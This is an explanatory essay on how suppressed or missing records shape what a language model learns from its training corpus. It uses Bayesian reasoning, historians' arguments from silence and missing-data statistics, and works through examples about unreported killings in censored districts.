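# Weighing silence in AI training data when records have been suppressed

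## What it means for evidence to be missing from training text

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, and what it can state about the past comes from its training corpus, the documents its developers collected for it to learn from. Many events are missing from any such corpus. Sometimes nobody wrote about the event, and sometimes the papers burned. In other cases, someone with power over the records deliberately prevented, removed or hid them, which is called suppression. Historians have long argued about what a gap in the record shows. Language models make the question harder because users usually cannot see which documents a model learned from.

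Suppose two districts had no reported killings last year. In the first, several newspapers compete for stories and nobody stops them, while in the second, reporting a killing is a crime. A corpus of text from both districts contains nothing about killings in either. A reader who knows the two press laws would be fairly confident that the first district was peaceful, but would have learned almost nothing about the second. A model asked whether anyone was killed in each district should also treat them differently, but it can't do so from the absence of reports alone.

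### From document to model

A model gets most of its factual knowledge from learning to predict the next word. It receives a stretch of text from the corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next word would get a slightly higher probability next time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, traces the intelligence of modern AI systems to training a predictor this way on a very large corpus. Wei's (2024) slides, *Intuitions on Language Models*, show how a model learns facts through this training. One example is a sentence about Joe Biden's first marriage. To assign a high probability to "Neilia Hunter" after "Biden married", a model must have learned whom Biden married.

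If a sentence is deleted from the training text, the model never has to predict its words and is never corrected on them. Nothing in next-word training marks the gap unless the remaining text happens to show it, whereas someone leafing through a paper file may notice that page 12 follows page 10.

Several teams have deliberately deleted text from training data and measured the effect. Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), picked trivia questions, removed every relevant document from a large web corpus (about 30% of it) and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse than a model trained on the full corpus when questions had originally had many relevant documents, but both models did badly when questions had had only a few. A model may therefore fail to answer questions about small, remote events even where nobody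 has censored anything.

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a small model trained on English, continued its training on Persian web text, and tested it in Persian on 500 facts with five candidate answers each. Its accuracy was 46.6% with the full Persian corpus, compared with 26.0% for a model that had seen no Persian. When the team deleted every Persian sentence that named the subjects of those facts, 30% of the corpus, accuracy fell to 32.4%. To check whether the drop came simply from having less text, they deleted a similar amount at random, and accuracy stayed at 47.2%. The English text still mentioned the same people and places, but little of that knowledge carried over. So, at least in a model this small, a report that survives only in a foreign language is a poor substitute for the local one.

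Removing less of the relevant text has less effect. When Oji and colleagues removed only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, accuracy stayed at 40.0%, probably because neighbouring sentences still linked the two. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, found the same pattern when they reran short stretches of the training of OLMo 2, a model whose corpus is public. Replacing the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact weakened learning. To prevent it, they had to replace every document that mentioned either half, which was between 17% and 44% of the documents in the stretch. A censor would therefore have to remove a great deal of text to keep a model from learning about a famous person's arrest, but a handful of deletions may be enough to hide a killing in a village that hardly anyone writes about.

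A gap in one training corpus can also carry over into later ones. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025), a paper on multilingual models, warns that what is missing from training data can become invisible in a model's output, and that the omission could become permanent as developers train new models on text that older models wrote.

### What silence is worth

Probability theory has a standard rule for changing one's mind in the light of an observation. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, give it in the form that suits silence best, with odds in place of probabilities. For a hypothesis H and an observation e, Bayes' rule is

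P(H | e) / P(¬H | e) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(e | H) / P(e | ¬H)]

where ¬H means that H is false and the bar means "given". The left side is the odds on H after the observation. The first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them where they were.

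Let H be "there was a killing in the district" and let the observation be silence. The likelihood ratio of silence is then the chance of finding no report if there was a killing, divided by the chance of finding none if there was not. If false reports are rare, the bottom of that fraction is close to 1. The top is 1 minus the coverage, where coverage is the probability that an event of this kind, had it happened, would be reported in the text. With a free press the coverage of killings might be 95%, and silence then cuts the odds to about a twentieth. Where reporting is a crime it might be 2%, and silence leaves the odds almost untouched. (In practice nobody knows exactly how well a ban works, and a full calculation has to allow for that.)

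This is enough to settle an old slogan, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". A version was in print by 1888, and Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used it in 2002 when inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that in ordinary cases the slogan is false, and needs three assumptions to show it:

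- One is not already certain that the hypothesis is true.
- The evidence one is looking for is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.
- One takes into account everything else one knows.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. If bear tracks around a cabin are more likely when a bear has visited than when none has, then finding no tracks is less likely when a bear has visited. The likelihood ratio of finding no tracks is therefore below 1, so finding none lowers the odds that a bear visited, for any starting odds short of certainty.

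Suppression affects the third assumption. In Stephens's example, a friend staying at the cabin always covers up bear tracks. Snow without tracks is then equally likely with or without a bear, so the ratio is 1 and the clean snow isn't evidence either way. The second district is in much the same position, except that few censors are as thorough as the friend. If a ban catches nine reports in ten, the ratio is somewhat below 1, and silence is still slight evidence against a killing.

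Stephens adds that one must have looked. Someone who never looked at the snow cannot cite the lack of tracks as evidence. Similarly, if a corpus's collectors never gathered the district's newspapers, the model's lack of information about a killing there reflects that gap and would be the same whether or not the killing happened. Stephens also notes that the argument shows which way belief should move but not how far, and that other evidence may outweigh it. The slogan is therefore right where no report would be expected even if the claim were true. Otherwise, silence counts against a claim to the extent that a report would be expected if it were true.

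How strongly a lack of evidence counts against a claim depends on the quality of the search. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) examines arguments such as "this drug is not toxic, because no toxic effects have appeared", which logic textbooks list as a fallacy. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) sets out the formulas, which need two properties of the test. Its sensitivity is the chance that it shows a toxic effect if the drug is toxic, and its selectivity is the chance that it shows none if the drug is harmless. Suppose the sensitivity is 70%, the selectivity is 90%, and the drug is as likely to be toxic as not. A toxic effect then makes the probability that the drug is toxic 87.5%, while a clean result makes the probability that it is harmless 75%. The clean result is weaker evidence but still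 useful. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) uses the same formulas to explain why "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is such a poor argument. Nobody has a test that would detect ghosts, and few people thought them likely in the first place.

The coverage of a corpus is like the sensitivity of a drug test, but the comparison is limited because sources in a corpus may not be independent. In the 2004 experiment, people found fifty clean studies more convincing than one, which is reasonable if the studies are independent. When a single censor controls fifty newspapers, their silence is closer to the evidence from one clean study than from fifty.

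Silence also differs from denial. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, consider a source that can affirm a claim, deny it or say nothing about it. If an official newspaper prints "there were no killings", the value of that denial as evidence depends on how readily the newspaper prints falsehoods. If it prints nothing about killings, its silence requires a different likelihood ratio.

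### Four reasons for silence

A corpus can lack any report of a killing for four reasons. The first is that no killing took place, and the lack of a report reflects what happened only in that case.

The second is that nobody recorded it, perhaps because the witnesses could not write, no reporter came, or no office had the job of counting. The third is accidental loss, through fire, flood, a dead web server or a failed crawl. The fourth is suppression, which includes articles that editors deleted on orders and articles that reporters never wrote for fear of prison. An article that was never written out of fear looks from outside just like a failure to record, but the cause is the threat, and lifting it would change what people write.

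The last three all lower coverage, but accident and suppression lower it in different ways. Fire mostly destroys files regardless of their contents. If it destroys 30% of an archive, roughly 70% of the reports on any subject should survive, and a researcher can estimate the loss from subjects that other records also cover. A censor may remove far less than 30% of the archive but take every report of a killing. The rest, such as football results and grain prices, then looks complete, and anyone who judges coverage by the general state of the collection will badly overestimate how well it covers the killing.

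Those who suppress records have different means and aims. States can jail reporters, seal archives and order websites to take pages down. Companies can write confidentiality clauses into settlements or threaten to sue. Rights holders, such as publishers, can block the programs that gather web text or demand that developers leave their work out. Model developers choose what enters the corpus and may filter it to improve quality, reduce legal risk or exclude violent material. They can also train a finished model to avoid a subject, which hides knowledge the model has.

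Motive matters because it is the best available guide to which records are missing. A publisher that withholds its whole archive over money reduces coverage of every subject, while a ministry that wants to hide killings removes reports of killings. Motive can still mislead, because a developer's filter against violent text may remove the same reports as the ministry would, even though nobody meant to conceal a death.

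Motive also matters when the silent party knows the answer. Harris and colleagues showed students a reference for a mathematics applicant that praised only punctuality and a smart appearance. The students' opinion of the applicant fell when the referee was the applicant's maths teacher, who would have known of any talent and had every reason to mention it. Their opinion did not reliably change when the referee was a tutor who met the applicant once a term. Young and colleagues tested the opposite motive as well, with 325 people who read about a politician ignoring a question. When an admission would have hurt the politician's own side, readers took the silence as a sign that the damaging claim was true, so the likelihood ratio of silence can be above 1. The effect was stronger if the politician was the responsible minister or was speaking in a parliament where lying was illegal.

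That result doesn't directly apply to the second district. The politician knew the answer and chose to say nothing, but the district's reporters may want to publish, and the motive for silencing them is that of whoever wrote the law. If the ban was in force before anyone died and applies whether or not anyone does, the silence it produces is not evidence of a killing.

Someone interpreting a corpus that doesn't mention an event can first check whether an event of this kind would have left a record at all. They can then calculate how much the silence counts as evidence if records may have been suppressed, and decide when signs of suppression support the claim that the event happened. The next step is to search the text for traces of removal and estimate how many events went unrecorded. After that, they can examine what the model absorbed from a censored corpus, what filled the gap where reliable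 sources were scarce, and whether the model lacks a fact or has learned to withhold it. Building a model that allows for suppression, and testing whether it does so well, draws on all of these steps.

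## Checking whether the event would have left a record

Historians and philosophers have worked out several tests of whether an event, had it happened, would have left a record. Most concern one author who fails to mention one event, so they need adapting to fit a training corpus.

### What historians ask of a silent document

Historians call an inference from a source's failure to mention something an argument from silence. In 1966 John Lange, writing in the journal *History and Theory*, drew the conditions for a good one from older manuals of historical method. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, lists them:

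- A document survives that does not mention the event.
- Its author meant to list every event of that kind.
- The author could not have overlooked the event if it had happened.

A police register of deaths in custody might meet all three conditions. A travel diary fails the second, and so does a training corpus as a whole, because nobody collected it to list every killing in a district. One therefore has to apply the test to particular documents in the corpus, such as the register or a local paper that tries to report every killing.

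Lange's conditions don't cover whether the author was free to write. An officer who keeps the register may see a death and leave it out on orders. Such an officer arguably no longer means to list everything, which would violate the second condition, but nobody can tell that from the register's title page. Duncan's main example has the same gap. Sherlock Holmes infers from a stable dog's silence that the dog knew the horse thief. He never rules out that the thief drugged the dog, although someone had drugged the stable boy.

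Even a source that looks complete can have gaps. The annals of Bergen in Norway recorded other fires but omitted a major one of about 1225–30, which archaeologists found by digging. The blog post *8 Examples of the Weaknesses of the Argument from Silence* (2022) collects cases like this, several of them from the philosopher Timothy McGrew. Pliny the Younger described the eruption of Vesuvius in two letters without mentioning the destruction of Pompeii. The church historian Eusebius left the deaths of the emperor Constantine's wife and son out of his life of Constantine, and McGrew guesses that a Christian writer would have found the murders hard to justify. The post first calls for rejecting the argument from silence but ends by allowing it some weight as part of a cumulative case. The cases could not justify rejecting it, because in all of them a source missed something real, so they show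 that this happens but not how often.

Lange thought that arguments from silence could only ever be suggestive, and hoped that a historian and a probability theorist would one day write guidelines for them. McGrew's 2014 paper *The Argument from Silence* supplied the probability. It breaks the problem into three questions, which Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, applies to a dispute about the Gospels:

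- If the event happened, how probable is it that the author noticed it?
- If the author noticed it, how probable is it that the author recorded it?
- If the author recorded it, how probable is it that the record survived and that historians know of it?

Writing H for the event, and N, R and S for noticing, recording and surviving, the chance that all three happened is

P(N | H) × P(R | H, N) × P(S | H, N, R)

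Coverage is at least as high as this product, because word of the event might also have reached us by another route. Suppose the event initially has a 50% probability and false reports are rare. If each of the three probabilities is 0.9, the product is about 73%, and silence raises the probability that nothing happened from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, the product is only 30%, and silence raises that probability to just under 60%. For the product to reach the 95% coverage assumed earlier for killings under a free press, three equal probabilities would each have to be above 98%.

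McGrew thinks people find arguments from silence appealing because they overestimate how likely a source was to mention something. Knowing about an omission also distorts the judgement. Someone who opens the life of Constantine without knowing what it omits might well be curious to see how Eusebius handles the killings, while someone who knows they are missing may find the gap natural. One precaution is to list the events a source ought to mention before searching it, including some that other evidence has already established.

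Having several steps creates a separate problem, because people often overestimate the probability that several things will all happen. When Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, gave people more experience with the component events, the overestimation did not shrink. It is safer to estimate the probability of each step and multiply than to guess the combined probability.

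### Whether the report would have reached the reader

McGrew's questions suit a single ancient author. Someone who judges a rumour today relies on a whole system of reporters, editors and distributors, and often dismisses the rumour with the thought that gave Goldberg's (2011) *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* its title. Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, sets out the five conditions under which, according to Goldberg, a belief formed this way can be knowledge (Goldberg adds a further clause to exclude beliefs that are true by luck):

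1. A source exists that tends to report matters of this kind.
2. The source reliably uncovers and publishes them.
3. Enough time has passed for it to find out and report.
4. The person has come across no such report.
5. The person would have come across a report if the source had made one.

The common methods of suppression break different conditions.

| Method of suppression | Condition it breaks |
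|---|---|
| A government closes the district's newspapers | 1, a source exists |
| Police jail reporters, or a company's settlement binds witnesses to secrecy | 2, reliable coverage |
| A ministry seals its files for fifty years | 3, enough time |
| A court orders a website to delete a story, or a state blocks the site | 5, reports would arrive |

The fourth condition, that no report has turned up, is the only one that holds under all of these methods, because successful suppression produces silence. A reader who checks only that condition therefore cannot rule out suppression.

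With a training corpus, the fifth condition applies to the people who collected the text. A printed story may have reached every household in the district without ever reaching them. The third condition also matters, because every corpus has a closing date and an event from the week before it may have left few reports. Someone using the finished model relies on its answers instead of the corpus itself. If its developers trained it to avoid the subject, it may not mention a killing even when it learned about it.

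### Canada and Detroit

Bayruns García compares two invented people who reason alike. Victoria, who works in present-day Manhattan, overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She correctly rejects the claim, reasoning that she would have heard by now from *The New York Times* or another large paper. Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s, overhears that the police keep pulling over black drivers in a co-worker's neighbourhood for no legitimate reason. He rejects this too, reasoning that he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*, but in the story it is true.

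The declaration of war and the traffic stops both have a source, and both have met with silence. They first differ on the second condition. A declaration of war is a public act, and rival newspapers could all report it within the hour without relying on a doubtful witness. The traffic stops are scattered, and the drivers know the most about them. Bayruns García argues that a reporter with a racial prejudice will tend to mistake a trustworthy black witness for an untrustworthy one, and so won't investigate.

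Jim's reasoning also fails on the fifth condition. A black-owned newspaper is more likely to run the story, but it has less money, fewer newsstands carry it, and Jim may take its cheap newsprint as a sign of poor reporting. Its small staff may also have to choose between covering the traffic stops and covering the city's underfunding of schools. Either obstacle alone would spoil the inference.

Little of this is suppression as defined here. The reporter who misjudges a witness isn't deliberately hiding anything, but coverage falls much as it would under a censor. Someone who finds no press law and concludes that coverage must be good will repeat Jim's mistake. Jim would also struggle to discover this mistake, since he would learn how well the newspapers cover the police largely from the newspapers. A model has the same difficulty, because it learned most of what it knows about a district's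 press from the corpus whose coverage is in doubt.

A third character, Thomas, lives in eighteenth-century Philadelphia and hears that settlers have attacked a Native American village near Germantown. He dismisses the story because he assumes the *Pennsylvania Gazette* would have reported it. The story happens to be false, so Thomas is right. But the *Gazette* rarely reported such attacks, so he would have dismissed a true story just as readily. Similarly, a model that correctly denies a killing may still have reasoned badly.

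Bayruns García takes seriously the objection that the *Free Press* was presumably reliable about news in general, so Jim seems justified if news in general is the relevant subject. Part of the reply is that racial injustice keeps Jim from even conceiving that the paper might be worse on this subject than on others. This may well explain why Jim doesn't notice the problem, but it leaves open how broadly anyone else should define the subject. A workable rule is to group events whose reporting faces the same obstacles. Police stops of black drivers then belong with black residents' other complaints about the police, and the paper's record on baseball or city elections is irrelevant. The group can't be too narrow either, because a single event provides no track record to check.

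### Following a record into the corpus

Three steps are too few for a training corpus. *Inference from absence* (Wallach 2019) quotes the historian David Henige, who lists five for ordinary historical evidence: someone must witness the event and record it, and the record must then be preserved, found and understood. A corpus has six: someone must witness the event and write about it, and the text must then be archived, digitised, crawled (copied automatically from the web) and survive filtering.

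In a well-known account of the early stages, *Silencing the past*, the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (2015) argues that silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to build narratives, and when they decide in retrospect what was significant. Witnessing and writing belong to the first moment and archiving to the second. The last two don't match any single stage, but they affect how many later documents repeat a fact and which collections somebody will pay to scan. This matters because a language model learns little from facts that only a few documents mention.

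Trouillot warns that the moments overlap in practice, and that different silences need different remedies. One chapter recovers the story of a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution. The evidence was already in the documents, and Trouillot only had to rearrange it. Western historians' neglect of the revolution as a whole was harder to undo, because contemporaries had found the revolution unthinkable and the sources already treated it as insignificant. A developer could fix the first kind of silence by making better use of text already in the corpus, but no processing of the corpus can restore a report that nobody wrote.

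Digitising can also leave gaps in the record. Libraries scan some newspapers and not others, software misreads faded print, and an online edition may lack material from the paper edition, as happened with articles from Chinese law journals of the 1950s.

Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of web pages. Its crawler fetches only a sample of the pages on most sites and skips sites that disallow it. Publishers can also ask for their pages to be removed, as *The New York Times* did in 2023. A request doesn't prove that the text is gone from every copy, so one has to search the corpus itself. Removing Victoria's newspaper could erase an investigation that only it ran, but would hardly affect the coverage of a war with Canada, which hundreds of other outlets would have reported.

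Filtering is the stage readers are least likely to think of. In 2019 Google researchers built C4, a widely used corpus, from Common Crawl pages and discarded every page containing a word from a list of obscene terms, which included "rape". Bayruns García describes how Ida B. Wells, a part owner of a Memphis newspaper, published evidence in 1892 against the common belief that black men lynched for rape were guilty. The filter would discard a web page that described her article in those words, although the developers were only trying to keep out pornography.

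### One report, stage by stage

Jim's case illustrates the whole chain. Suppose the police did stop black drivers without cause in one Detroit neighbourhood in 1985. How likely is it that a report from the time is in a training corpus today? The numbers below are illustrative guesses, one pessimistic and one generous for each stage. Each is conditional on the report having got through the earlier stages.

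| Stage | How the report could drop out | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnessing | Each driver knows of one stop and nobody sees the pattern | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Writing | A reporter disbelieves the drivers, and the black-owned paper has nobody to send | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Archiving | No library keeps the smaller paper | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Digitising | Nobody scans it, or the software garbles the text | 0.4 | 0.7 |
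| Crawling | The scans sit behind a login, or their owner refuses crawlers | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Filtering | A quality filter discards the garbled text | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| All six | | 0.02 | 0.24 |

Silence lowers a starting estimate of 50% to about 49% on the low guess and 43% on the high guess. Even though every high guess is at least 0.6, about three reports in four would still be lost.

The table follows a single report, and two things could change the result a good deal. One is that a court, a historian or a retired officer may have described the stops in the decades since, and each account would have its own route into the corpus. If anyone did write about the stops later, a corpus collected now may cover 1985 better than Jim's newspapers did at the time.

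The number of reports also matters. If twenty reports exist and each independently has a 20% chance of reaching the corpus, the chance that at least one arrives is almost 99%. Victoria's inference would therefore hold even if most reports were lost at later stages, but not if a common cause, such as a single press law at the writing stage or a single filter rule at the end, stopped all twenty at once.

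### When nobody knows the coverage

Someone could fairly object that all of these probabilities are invented. Lange argued in 1966 that an event may be the only one of its kind, in which case there are no similar events from which to estimate how often historians hear of them. Duncan adds that Bayes' rule needs numbers as inputs, and that "would have mentioned" is ultimately an expert's judgement, which an audience may or may not accept. The objection seems right as far as exact figures go.

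Milstead replies that a range from the strongest to the weakest reasonable values is often enough. Milstead's example is an argument by the Victorian critic Walter Cassels. The fourth-century writer Eusebius quotes the second-century bishop Papias but reports nothing from him about the Gospels of Luke and John. Cassels took this as evidence that the two Gospels had no authority in Papias's day. A record would have had to pass through both Papias and Eusebius to reach a modern reader, so the three questions become six. Milstead gives each author a 95% chance of having noticed that the Gospels had authority, but at most a 40% chance of recording it, since Papias was collecting oral sayings and Eusebius had little reason to cite support for books that nobody disputed. Milstead then gives Papias's work a 100% chance of reaching Eusebius, and a record by Eusebius a 25% chance of reaching the present.

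The product is under 4%, and the silence raises a 50% starting probability to about 51%. The 25% figure is odd, because the history by Eusebius that Cassels relied on survives. But replacing it with 100% only brings the result to 54%, so Cassels's argument is weak whichever figure is correct.

Rough numbers can also show that a silence is strong evidence. Wallach considers archaeologists who dig carefully at a site to find out whether people lived there in some period. Settled people leave a great deal of pottery and stone behind, and much of it lasts. If the dig has an 80% chance of finding traces that are there, and stray objects turn up at one uninhabited site in ten, then finding nothing cuts the odds that people lived there to a little over a fifth of what they were. With a 70% or 90% chance of detection, the odds would fall to about a third or a ninth, so finding nothing would still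 count against habitation. If the detection rate were 10%, as it might be for a rare fossil, and stray finds were negligible, finding nothing would lower the odds by only about a tenth.

Bounds on coverage don't help when they are too far apart. If coverage would be 95% with a free press and 2% under a ban, and nobody knows which was the case, the range allows almost any conclusion. The calculation then needs to include the probability that records were suppressed.

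Records from before and after a gap can sometimes help in estimating whether an event during the gap would have been recorded. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* describes the geologist Robert Stern's argument that the movement of the Earth's plates paused for several hundred million years. Evidence of plate movement survives from before and after that interval, so Stern infers that it would have survived from the interval too. Brewer points out that something peculiar to the interval may have destroyed it. Similarly, if a newspaper reported every known killing in 1990 and again in 2010, its coverage in those years is a fair guide to its coverage in 2000, unless a press law came and went in between. Suppression is the kind of change that defeats this method, so anyone who uses it has to find out whether the law, the owner or the editor changed during the gap.

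Brewer argues that scientists may treat missing evidence as evidence of absence even where they had little hope of finding any, because doing so leads them to test the assumptions behind that inference. This is a sensible research policy and a good reason to look up the press law, but it gives a model no grounds for telling a user that the killing didn't happen.

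## Calculating what silence is worth when suppression is possible

A reader who knows a district's press law can guess how much coverage to expect under it. Outsiders often don't know whether a ban is in force or whether anyone enforces it, but they can still do the calculation by including suppression in Bayes' rule as a separate uncertain quantity.

Let s be the probability that suppression is in force. Call the text being consulted a suppressed record if it is, and a free record if it isn't. The chance of silence after a real event is then a weighted average of the two cases:

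P(silence | event) = (1 − s) × P(silence | event, free record) + s × P(silence | event, suppressed record)

The chance of silence when nothing happened is 1 minus the chance of a false report, as before.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, the probability that a killing took place in a village last year is 10% before anyone searches the text (the prior). A free record would report a real killing with 90% probability, and a suppressed record with 5% probability. Either would contain a false report with 1% probability. Of a thousand such villages, 100 would have had a killing and 900 would not.

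If the record is free, 90 of the 100 killings appear in it and 10 do not. Of the 900 peaceful villages, 9 have a false report and 891 have none. So 10 of the 901 silent villages, or 1.1%, had a killing. If suppression is certain, 95 killings go unreported, and the share rises to 95 of 986, or 9.6%. When s is 0.5, the number of unreported killings is halfway between 10 and 95.

| | Free record (s = 0) | s = 0.5 | Suppressed record (s = 1) |
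|---|---|---|---|
| Killing, no report | 10 | 52.5 | 95 |
| No killing, no report | 891 | 891 | 891 |
| Probability of a killing after silence | 1.1% | 5.6% | 9.6% |

When suppression is certain, the probability rises back to almost 10% but no higher, because a ban on reporting killings makes a village where one occurred look about as quiet as a peaceful village. The likelihood ratio of silence is 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, so the reader still believes roughly what they did before opening the text. This may be surprising, since people who learn that a government bans such reports tend to find the silence sinister.

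Silence alone can raise the probability above the prior only if silence is more likely after a killing than without one. With these numbers, that requires the censor to let false reports through more often than true ones. Even a censor who blocked every true report and let every false one through would raise the probability only to 10.1%. Visible signs that someone removed a record are separate evidence and can raise the probability well above the prior.

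The s in the formula is the probability of suppression *if the event happened*. It is easy to confuse with the rate of suppression in ordinary weeks, which can be much lower because some governments censor only when they have something to hide. Suppose a ban is in force in 5% of ordinary weeks but follows 80% of killings. Then s is 0.8, and the probability that a killing happened, given silence, is 8.0%. Using 0.05 would wrongly give 1.6%. The rate in ordinary weeks doesn't affect the result because false reports are equally rare with and without a ban.

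### How much depends on s

The probability of a killing after silence rises almost in a straight line with s, the chance of suppression. It is 1.1% when s is 0, 2.0% when s is 0.1, and 2.9% when s is 0.2. The relative increase is largest when s is low. Raising s from 0 to 0.1 nearly doubles the probability, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 increases the probability by less than a tenth.

A better press makes s matter more. Suppose a free record would report 99% of killings instead of 90%. If the record is certain to be free, silence cuts the probability to 0.1%. If s is 0.1, the probability is still 1.2%, about ten times as high, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that someone suppressed the report. In general, silence cannot cut the odds much below s times their starting value, however thorough the free press would have been. Anyone using silence as strong evidence that nothing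 happened therefore has to show that suppression is very unlikely.

### The fishing net

Brewer credits the philosopher Elliott Sober with the first detailed account of when missing evidence counts as evidence. One of Sober's examples, which goes back to the physicist Arthur Eddington, fits censorship well. Someone draws a net through a lake and catches ten fish, all more than ten inches long. This catch is certain if all the fish in the lake are that long, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance if only half are, so it seems to show that they all are.

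Then it turns out that the holes in the net are so wide that any shorter fish swims through. As long as the lake has enough long fish to fill the net, the catch would have looked the same on either hypothesis, so it favours neither. Sober argues that the calculation should include how an observation came about, which here means asking how likely the catch was with this net.

If a ministry approved every article from a district, finding no killings in ten thousand of them is little better evidence that none happened than finding none in a few, because the ministry could have kept killings out of all of them.

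Real censorship filters less completely than Eddington's net, and a report that gets through is much stronger evidence than silence. In the worked example, a report of a killing in a suppressed record raises the probability from 10% to 36%, while silence lowers it only to 9.6%. (In a free record, a report would raise it to 91%.) Sober describes a similar imbalance with fossils. Finding a fossil midway between two species can be good evidence that they share an ancestor, but few organisms fossilise, so failing to find one is weak evidence that they don't. Sober suspects that the slogan about absence of evidence survives because people round such small effects down to nothing. Rounding does little harm when the drop is only from 10% to 9.6%.

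### Three ways for data to go missing

Statisticians face a similar problem when people skip survey questions or drop out of medical trials. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that made the data disappear. Statisticians now sort missing data into three classes on this basis, and *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, whose title abbreviates their names, explains them with a weighing scale:

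- **Missing completely at random:** every reading has the same chance of being absent. The scale's battery runs out, for instance.
- **Missing at random:** the chance differs between groups, but only according to something the analyst has on file. The scale misses more readings on a soft surface than on a hard one, and the analyst knows which surface it stood on.
- **Missing not at random:** the chance still varies after the analyst has taken everything on file into account. The scale may fail more often with heavy objects, so that the missing weights are mostly large ones.

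Suppose a hundred villages have one newspaper each, and 20 of the newspapers reported a killing. If a fire destroys 30 newspapers regardless of content, about 14 of the remaining 70 will report a killing. That is still 20%, so the percentage among the surviving newspapers is accurate without any correction.

Now suppose instead that a flood destroys 30 of the 50 newspapers from the mountains, where 15 of the 20 killings took place, and none of the 50 from the lowlands. Six of the 20 surviving mountain papers report a killing, as do 5 of the 50 lowland papers. The overall rate among surviving papers is 11 in 70, or 16%, which is below the true rate of 20%. An analyst who knows where each newspaper came from can correct this by applying the mountain papers' rate of 30% to all 50 mountain villages. That gives 15 killings, which together with the 5 in the lowlands makes 20.

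If 20 of 100 newspapers reported a killing and a censor pulped 15 of those 20, only 5 of the remaining 85 report one, and the reporting rate falls from 20% to 6%. Sorting the surviving newspapers by region doesn't correct this, because within each region the censor destroyed only newspapers that reported a killing. Data suppressed by subject is therefore "missing not at random", meaning that whether a report is missing depends on what it contains.

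Cruder suppression can be easier to account for. If a ministry closes every newspaper in one province, regardless of what they print, a reader who knows which province it was can treat the gap like one left by the flood. This doesn't work if the ministry chose the province because people were being killed there, which seems the more likely reason to close all of a province's newspapers.

Rubin showed that in Bayesian reasoning one can ignore the process that caused data to go missing if the data are missing at random and the quantities that govern which data go missing are separate from those under study. A censor who removes records based on their content breaks the first condition, so a calculation that leaves out s will generally be wrong.

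Missing records are harder to detect in a training corpus than in a survey. A skipped survey question leaves an empty box on the form, and the analyst can count the empty boxes. In a corpus, a village where a killing was censored looks the same as a village where no killing happened, because neither has a report. The formula with s accounts for this by treating both kinds of village as silent, but nobody can tell from the corpus alone how many reports are missing.

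### Drawing the censor into the graph

In *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, Mohan and Pearl (2018) represent the process as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable with missing values gets a separate node for its missingness, usually written R. R is 1 when the value is hidden and 0 when it isn't. Another node represents what the analyst sees, which is the true value when R is 0 and a blank when R is 1.

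Their example is a school survey that covers age, gender and obesity, in which some students don't give their weight. Once someone has drawn the arrows, the type of missing data follows mechanically. If students lose their questionnaires by accident, no arrow points at R. If teenagers of a certain age refuse to answer out of rebellion, an arrow runs from age to R, and since the school has everyone's age on file, the data are missing at random. If obese students withhold their weight out of embarrassment, the arrow runs from obesity to its own R, and the data are missing not at random.

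In the village example, arrows run to R from both the press law and the killing. The probability that the law is in force given that there was a killing is s. Drawing the diagram is useful mainly because it requires deciding what the censor reacts to. If the government passes the law in response to killings, for example, there is also an arrow from the killing to the law.

Mohan and Pearl consider a survey in which the very rich and the very poor conceal their incomes, which creates an arrow from income to its own missingness. They show that without further information or assumptions, no method can recover the true distribution of income, even from infinitely many responses.

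The same applies to text. Suppose that 19 villages in every thousand have a report of a killing. With the coverage and false-report figures used above, about 1% of villages had a killing if the record is free, and 22.5% did if it was suppressed. If a developer collected ten times as much text from the same place, both estimates would be more precise, but the developer still couldn't tell which was right.

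The data also can't always show whether the troublesome arrow exists. Mohan and Pearl give two diagrams that no statistical test can distinguish, although they require different estimates. When at least two variables have gaps, tests that Mohan and Pearl found can refute the assumption that data are missing at random, but no test can confirm it. The value of s therefore has to come largely from evidence outside the silent text, such as press laws, court orders and the accounts of reporters who left.

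Two remedies avoid the impossibility by adding information. One is to follow up a random sample of the people who didn't respond, as researchers in Zambia did with patients who had dropped out of HIV treatment. The equivalent here is to send investigators to a random sample of the silent villages.

The other uses a variable that the censor leaves alone. Mohan and Pearl recover incomes this way from applicants' work experience. For the villages, it could be a burial register. Say that outsiders have established what happened in some of the villages. Of those with a killing, 80% buried a young man that year, compared with 10% of the others. Across all the villages, 24% did. If p is the share of villages with a killing, then

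0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.24

and p is 20%. This works only if the register is honest and the villages outsiders know about are typical in their burials. A censor who also edits the register would spoil it.

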